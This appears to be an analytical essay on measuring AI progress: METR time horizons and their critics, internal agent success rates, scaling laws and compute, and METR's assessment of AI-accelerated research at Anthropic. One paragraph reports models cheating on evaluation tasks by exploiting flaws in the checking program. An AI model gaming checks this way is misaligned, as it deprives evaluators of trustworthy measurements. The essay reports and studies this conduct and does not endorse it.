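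METR pays programmers to attempt the tasks and times them. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. METR then runs a model on the same tasks, records how often it succeeds, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

In this formula, t is the length of a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve as the ECI's, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes people.

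Two published values are enough to calculate a model's whole curve. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two horizons are log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings apart. Over that range the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so β is ln 4 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the model's odds of success by about 1.5. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so the formula gives a success rate of 71%. For an eight-hour task, it gives 43%.

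Because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had passed 60% of the tasks at its horizon instead of 50%, and its odds of success had also been 1.5 times as high at every other task length, its horizon would have been twice as long.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish the same task in minutes. A model with that horizon still cannot do everything a person can do in 12 hours. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Length may also be a bad guide to difficulty for some kinds of work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI saw no correlation between a job's price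 and a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow the hours a job takes.

### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. In March it corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Published figures therefore come from different versions of the measurement:

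| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Version of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before the correction |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | After the correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | Before the correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | Before the correction |
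| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (date of test) | At least 16 hours | After the correction |

In an interview with Lee, METR's Joel Becker remembered the estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours. The later figure of 12 hours is 17% lower, which fits the size of the correction.

The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the fit:

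| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three doubling times date from January 2026, before the correction, which should change them little. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, and at a rate of one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubled nearly eight times between the start of 2024 and November 2025. The 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days.

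The choice of time window matters much more. The fit since 2019 assumes a constant pace, which is hard to reconcile with the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 using other tests. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, cites the agreement between the shorter fit and Epoch AI's finding, and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. However, a fit to two years of models is more sensitive to chance, because a few unusually strong or weak models can change the slope.

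Changing the tasks also changed the trend. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its new doubling time for the whole series lies within the old uncertainty interval, but METR warns that this is weak reassurance, because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks would give and the two suites share many tasks.

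The 80% horizon has also risen, but not always at the same rate as the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models. Readers who commented on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 80% horizon rose quickly up to OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, and more slowly afterwards. Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon caused much excitement, stayed on the existing straight trend line at 80%. Some of these readers, and some METR staff, suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% values. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Claude Mythos Preview then reached about four hours at 80%.

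### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. If the suite has ten tasks near a model's horizon, one more success raises the pass rate there from 50% to 60%, which on a curve like Opus 4.5's corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. The shorter tasks in the fit reduce this effect, but they provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

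METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the 1.1 suite as "nearly saturated". METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that suite, so it gave only a lower limit for Mythos Preview. A lower limit cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the spring of 2026.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post by outside critics, calls for tasks that take from 16 hours to five days and questions why METR has added so few. Cost is one reason. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and three successful attempts cost at least $24,000, not counting failures. Another reason is that few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to help calibrate a test.

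Cheating also makes horizons uncertain. In June 2026 METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the runs in which the model had cheated, and considered none of them robust. A model cheats when it satisfies the checking program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program. Suppose that out of 100 runs on long tasks, 40 succeed without cheating, 30 fail and 30 cheat. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator drops those runs. With Opus 4.5's slope, the gap between 40% and 70% corresponds to three doublings of the horizon, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating.

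### How good the human times are

Every time horizon depends on measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers these measurements too poor to support any conclusion. In METR's original study, most tasks between one minute and several hours long came from a collection called HCAST. METR used 286 successful human attempts at 97 of these tasks, or about three per task, and recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that three acquaintances of METR's staff cannot represent software engineers in general.

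He also objects that METR paid the engineers by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. On a task that took people four hours on average, an engineer earning $75 an hour would get an extra $150 for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest. Stretching the work by an hour would earn $75 but might forfeit the $300. Therefore, mainly engineers who didn't expect to be the fastest had a financial reason to stall.

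Errors in human times affect estimates of the horizons much more than estimates of how fast the horizons grow. The number of doublings between models A and B is log₂(h_B/h_A), which depends only on the ratio of their horizons, h_B and h_A. If the engineers took twice as long as typical programmers on every task, both horizons would be double what they should be, and the error would cancel. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

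ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which would distort the estimated doubling time. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the horizons of recent models too low. The January estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 877 days later, which is a doubling every 148 days. If typical engineers would need twice the recorded time on the tasks that set GPT-5's horizon, its horizon would be 428 minutes and the doubling time 127 days, so METR would have underestimated the pace. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check for this bias.

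Witkin's complaint about sampling is therefore a good reason to distrust claims like "this model can do five-hour tasks", but a weaker reason to doubt that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Clean tasks and a low bar

Witkin also argues that the tasks are unlike real work, and METR's own paper contains evidence for this. A program scores every task. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model in the original study completed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

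In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts its chart, METR acknowledges that its tasks are far "cleaner" than most paid work and says it expects horizons to differ greatly between fields. Its follow-up research found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept. The 30% ceiling comes from a study published in March 2025, several generations of models ago, so it does not show what models achieve on messy tasks now. The gap between clean and messy tasks is more likely to persist than the ceiling, because developers train models on clean tasks.

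Some models may also have seen answers in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR had used. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. Memorisation would distort the trend in horizons if newer models had memorised more solutions than older ones.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written when the result for Mythos Preview came out in May 2026, Marcus objected to METR's 50% standard, while accepting for the sake of argument that its measurements were careful. He argues that reliability has been generative AI's main weakness, and that a chart of tasks a model fails half the time does not address it. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 would give a 95% horizon of under two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Both figures are far outside the published range, so they only illustrate how much a stricter standard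 could matter.

METR publishes time horizons for 80% success but not for 99%. A 99% horizon would be very hard to measure, because one faulty task in a hundred would lower a perfect model's score to 99%. Distinguishing a 99% success rate from 97% would take hundreds of faultless tasks at each length. Whether a 50% success rate is too low depends on the use. A programmer who can check a result in ten minutes gains a lot from an agent that saves a day's work half the time, but a company that sends results straight to customers can't accept half of them being wrong.

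Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. The critics who asked METR for longer tasks say it misses improvements that users noticed during 2025 because it does not test models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. If both are right, some of the gains on METR's chart came from tools rather than from the models themselves, and the chart leaves out other gains from tools.

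### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, because researchers bring their own tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at requests from the company's researchers between January and July. An AI classifier assessed whether each request succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome and data points from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose at several task lengths, but a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

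The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives rates for work that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied at least as much by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and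 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the variation may come from task length, since monitoring a run probably involves shorter tasks than writing software to run finished models.

Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. From the two companies' data, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for failures that aren't the model's fault, which happen when a researcher's request is ambiguous or impossible or when a tool breaks. If one request in ten failed this way, a model that succeeded on 72% of all requests would have completed 80% of the rest. The adjustment lengthens OpenAI's horizon, but Naam finds that uncertainty about the adjustment's size leaves his conclusions largely intact.

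OpenAI's two October rates allow a rough check. If the midpoints of their ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through 46% and 35% has a slope of 0.46 per doubling of task length, close to the 0.41 of Opus 4.5. The curve crosses 50% at about 2 hours 15 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to test the curve's shape, and 16 minutes is far outside the range they cover. Still, this unadjusted calculation makes an 80% horizon of tens of minutes at most look plausible.

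Naam compares these horizons with what METR's method would give for similar models, which he estimates from ECI scores using a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting benchmark horizons are roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, or 41 times Google's. An error of five points in the ECI would double or halve either ratio, and the index is least certain for the strongest models. A comparison without the ECI also shows a large gap. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's suite was about four hours, but seven months later OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

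### Why the two measures differ

Much of the gap may come from whose working time each estimate uses. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code. Someone who works with that code every day may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to such an insider, a task that METR counts as five hours could count as half an hour for them. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold, which models would close in seven or eight months at one doubling every four months. But ten is the top of the estimate, and a smaller correction would leave larger gaps.

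The way OpenAI estimates task length could also shorten its 80% horizon. Nobody timed a person on these requests, and the classifier will sometimes misclassify long tasks as short or short tasks as long. These errors make success appear to depend less on length than it does. The curve of success against task length becomes flatter and drops below 80% at a much shorter length, even if its 50% point hardly moves.

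The success rate also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. They might give agents only the work that suits them, which would raise the rate, or try harder requests as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's records include vague instructions, unfamiliar systems and colleagues' half-finished code, which METR's tasks mostly lack.

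More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The published rates for March and October also imply that the 80% horizon hardly grew, but that the 50% horizon grew much faster. Using the same midpoints, the March rates of 23% and 13% give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had risen to 2 hours 15 minutes and the 80% horizon to 16 minutes. The 50% horizon thus doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's suite.

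The 80% figures are less certain because they lie furthest from the data. Still, this pattern would make sense if vague requests and broken tools cause a steady share of failures at every task length. A better model would then complete more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against early hopes of leaving agents unsupervised than against the claim that they can attempt increasingly long tasks. It covers only a few months at one company, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

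### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR has moved towards longer and messier tasks. In its report of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities have continued to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

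METR estimated the lengths of the added tasks. This avoids paying people for weeks of work, but it weakens the method's main advantage, which was measuring difficulty by timing people. It also raises the risk of an error that distorts the trend. If METR overestimates how long the new tasks take but has the right times for short tasks, the newest models' time horizons will be too long, and progress will look faster than it was.

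In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations for METR, whose researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him.

A score of zero on a new test is weak evidence about the future. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3's games also began near zero and rose steeply within six months. But a program can score a game immediately, so developers can easily train models on the results. Someone at METR has to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it would be useful, and it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works. Developers have far fewer such judgements to train on, so progress on these tasks could be much slower.

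## What drives the pace

Developers improve their models by using more computing power for training and by finding methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. AI systems can now speed up the search for such methods by writing code and running experiments for researchers. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of that conclusion.

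### What more computing power buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), and C₀ is a constant. This is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

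The gains from scaling are expensive but predictable. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They separated the effects of a model's size, N parameters, and the length of its training text, D tokens:

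L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two shrink as the model and the text grow. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase in budget mostly on size, with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

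DeepMind tested this against Gopher, its earlier model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, used similar compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, the smaller size adds 0.03 to the loss and the extra text removes 0.09, so the total falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most benchmarks, so a better method improved the model without more compute.

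Scaling laws predict loss, which does not directly measure what a model can do. They also describe training on text, but much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, for which there is less public evidence.

### Adding up compute and methods

Researchers combine increases in compute and improvements in methods into one quantity, effective compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an earlier year's methods. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year.

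Compute doubles 2.3 times a year and efficiency 1.6 times, so compute accounts for about 59% of the growth. Together they double effective compute every 93 days. The time horizon METR measures has doubled at a similar rate since 2024, every 89 days, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

The efficiency estimate is the weaker of the two. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the halving time at about eight months in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. With compute growing 5-fold in every case, these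 estimates give very different totals:

| Efficiency estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 24% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 9-fold | 27% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 14-fold | 39% |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 20-fold | 46% |
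| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 26-fold | 51% |

Compounded over the four years since ChatGPT's release, the lowest rate would multiply effective compute by about 5,000 and the highest by nearly 490,000.

The multiplication also treats compute and efficiency as independent, which they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 by removing innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested explained only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work estimated. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. If the advantage of newer methods also grows with compute, slower growth in compute would reduce the measured gains in efficiency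 too.

### Money, chips and electricity

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. If costs kept growing at that rate from one billion, the largest run would cost about $80 billion in 2032 and over a trillion in 2035, and funders would have to expect a return to spend that much.

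So far, revenue has grown fast enough to make such spending easier to justify. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. The leading companies' combined revenue growth was approaching 10-fold a year. But Todd points out that part of Anthropic's growth came from taking customers from rivals, which becomes harder once it has most of the market.

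Power stations and chip factories take time to build, even when there is money to pay for them. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues examined limits from electricity, chip production, training data and the delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chips. If training compute grew 5-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training runs would reach that size in 5.7 years, around the end of 2028.

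A slowdown could come sooner if developers have already used up a source of growth that required relatively little compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If a developer uses 99 units of compute for training with text and 1 for reinforcement learning, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning only doubles the total. Another hundredfold increase raises the total about 50-fold.

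In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Using more compute per answer is cheaper, but users have to pay for it every time. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about his series on AI and compute.

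The two ECI records since September 2026 were above the earlier trend, so the slowdown had not appeared on that index by November, but this does not refute a prediction about 2027. A better test would be how much compute each laboratory now uses for reinforcement learning, but the laboratories do not publish those figures. Ord's estimate also comes from early reasoning models, and better methods could make each unit of reinforcement learning more productive.

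### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about 15 people and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, amounts of training compute, records of efficiency gains, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

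The public part relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models matter a great deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR placed them on the timeline by the day when most employees could use them, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes. Adding the later internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

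The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in the models' scores but not METR's choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is assumed to be distributed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

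When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Low early scores would make the acceleration look larger than it was. For instance, a rise from 15 points a year to 29 is a factor of 1.9, but if the earlier rate was really 21 points a year, the factor would be 1.4.

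Most of the METR team estimated an overall acceleration of about twofold for "well-specified tasks", those with clear instructions and gradable results, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Beforehand, they had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because better methods become harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Their estimate is therefore less likely to be a result of their expectations.

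METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and guessed that AI's share was about 80%. If the pace had doubled, that share would mean it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

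Readers cannot check how METR reached the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of efficiency gains and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

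Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also needs companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities work and safety work before METR had reached any conclusion.

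METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in methods, compute or data over the next twelve months. This is evidence against Ord's timetable, at least for one company, but it is weak because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information came in.

### Other ways to read the Anthropic trend

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that does not require AI to have sped up research. Anthropic may have made large-scale reinforcement learning work a year later than OpenAI did. The frontier's ECI growth roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but growth in Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. On this reading, each company had one doubling, rather than the whole frontier having two and becoming four times as fast.

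This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also explains why including all developers lowers the estimate, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration would already be part of the comparison period. It does not explain why METR came to think that AI was causing most of the acceleration a year later. METR's reasons for that are in the redacted material, so readers have to judge the public argument without seeing METR's evidence.

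Model size could account for another part. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suspected a large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by moderately faster growth. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. Of the two, only the steeper slope would also speed up later years. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and a new model family adds 8 points once, it gains 23 points in the first year but 15 again in the second. METR's unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but there are so few that the new slope is hard to measure.

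AECI could also exaggerate the change in useful ability, as Naam argues about such benchmarks in general, but Anthropic has not released records of real work as detailed as those he used for OpenAI.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

For AI to double the overall pace of progress without any change in compute growth, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

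Compute contributes part of the growth in capability, and that part has not sped up. Better methods must therefore supply all the extra progress. If methods normally contribute a share s of the growth, and overall progress becomes m times as fast, methods must improve faster by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)/s

With s at 40% and m at 2, the factor is 3.5. Cotra's figure of about 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between one half and two thirds.

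Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute does not grow any faster than before, speeding up discovery 3.5-fold requires about 12 times the labour. The result depends strongly on both the measured acceleration and the share:

| Overall acceleration | Labour speed-up if methods contribute 40% | Labour speed-up if methods contribute 60% |
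|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 | 12-fold | 7-fold |
| 3 | 36-fold | 19-fold |

Cotra allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI causes and gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. Her figure describes a researcher who does everything ten times faster. This differs from giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten usually gets less than ten times as much done as one person.

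Anthropic's staff reported a similar number. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

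An OpenAI survey of its own researchers suggests a smaller effect. Asked what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, the median researcher said 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its members. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a researcher who would give up 40% of the team thinks that agents make the remaining 60% about as productive as the full team would be without them, a speed-up of about 1.7. A 12-fold speed-up would justify giving up 92% of the team. The survey concerned coding agents at a different company, and people may be reluctant to say that they would do without colleagues, but these factors would have to have a very large effect to explain the gap between 1.7 and 12.

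Faster individual work does not speed up a company by the same amount either. Suppose a researcher spends one day writing an experiment and waits one day for the result. An agent that makes the writing 12 times faster shortens the cycle from 2 days to 1.08, which is 1.85 times as fast. Researchers can use the free time to start more experiments if they have enough compute and good ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now try far more of them.

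Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa states that Claude checked the mathematics but no human reviewer did. The calculation depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. If an agent writes 200 lines where a person would have written 100, the line count doubles even though no more work gets done.

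### What the laboratories count

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish other measures of AI's part in their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings, so a change in how generously they judge other Claude models could affect the trend. How much this speeds up research also depends on what happens to the rest of the work. If people spent no time on the 26% and worked as before on everything else, they would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. Agents that also helped with the other 74% would raise that figure, and time spent supervising would lower it.

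Spending on agents at OpenAI has risen even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000 a day, more than double September's figure. Over 250 working days, the median would be $600,000 a year. This shows how heavily researchers rely on agents, but OpenAI pays less than list price, and spending doesn't measure what the research achieves. A researcher who runs ten agents and keeps one result spends ten times as much as one who gets a good result on the first attempt.

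Companies may also have reasons to present these measures selectively. A high figure can impress investors, but it can also trigger a company's own safety commitments. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

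That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends more on how it treats that uncertainty than on the measurement.

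### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

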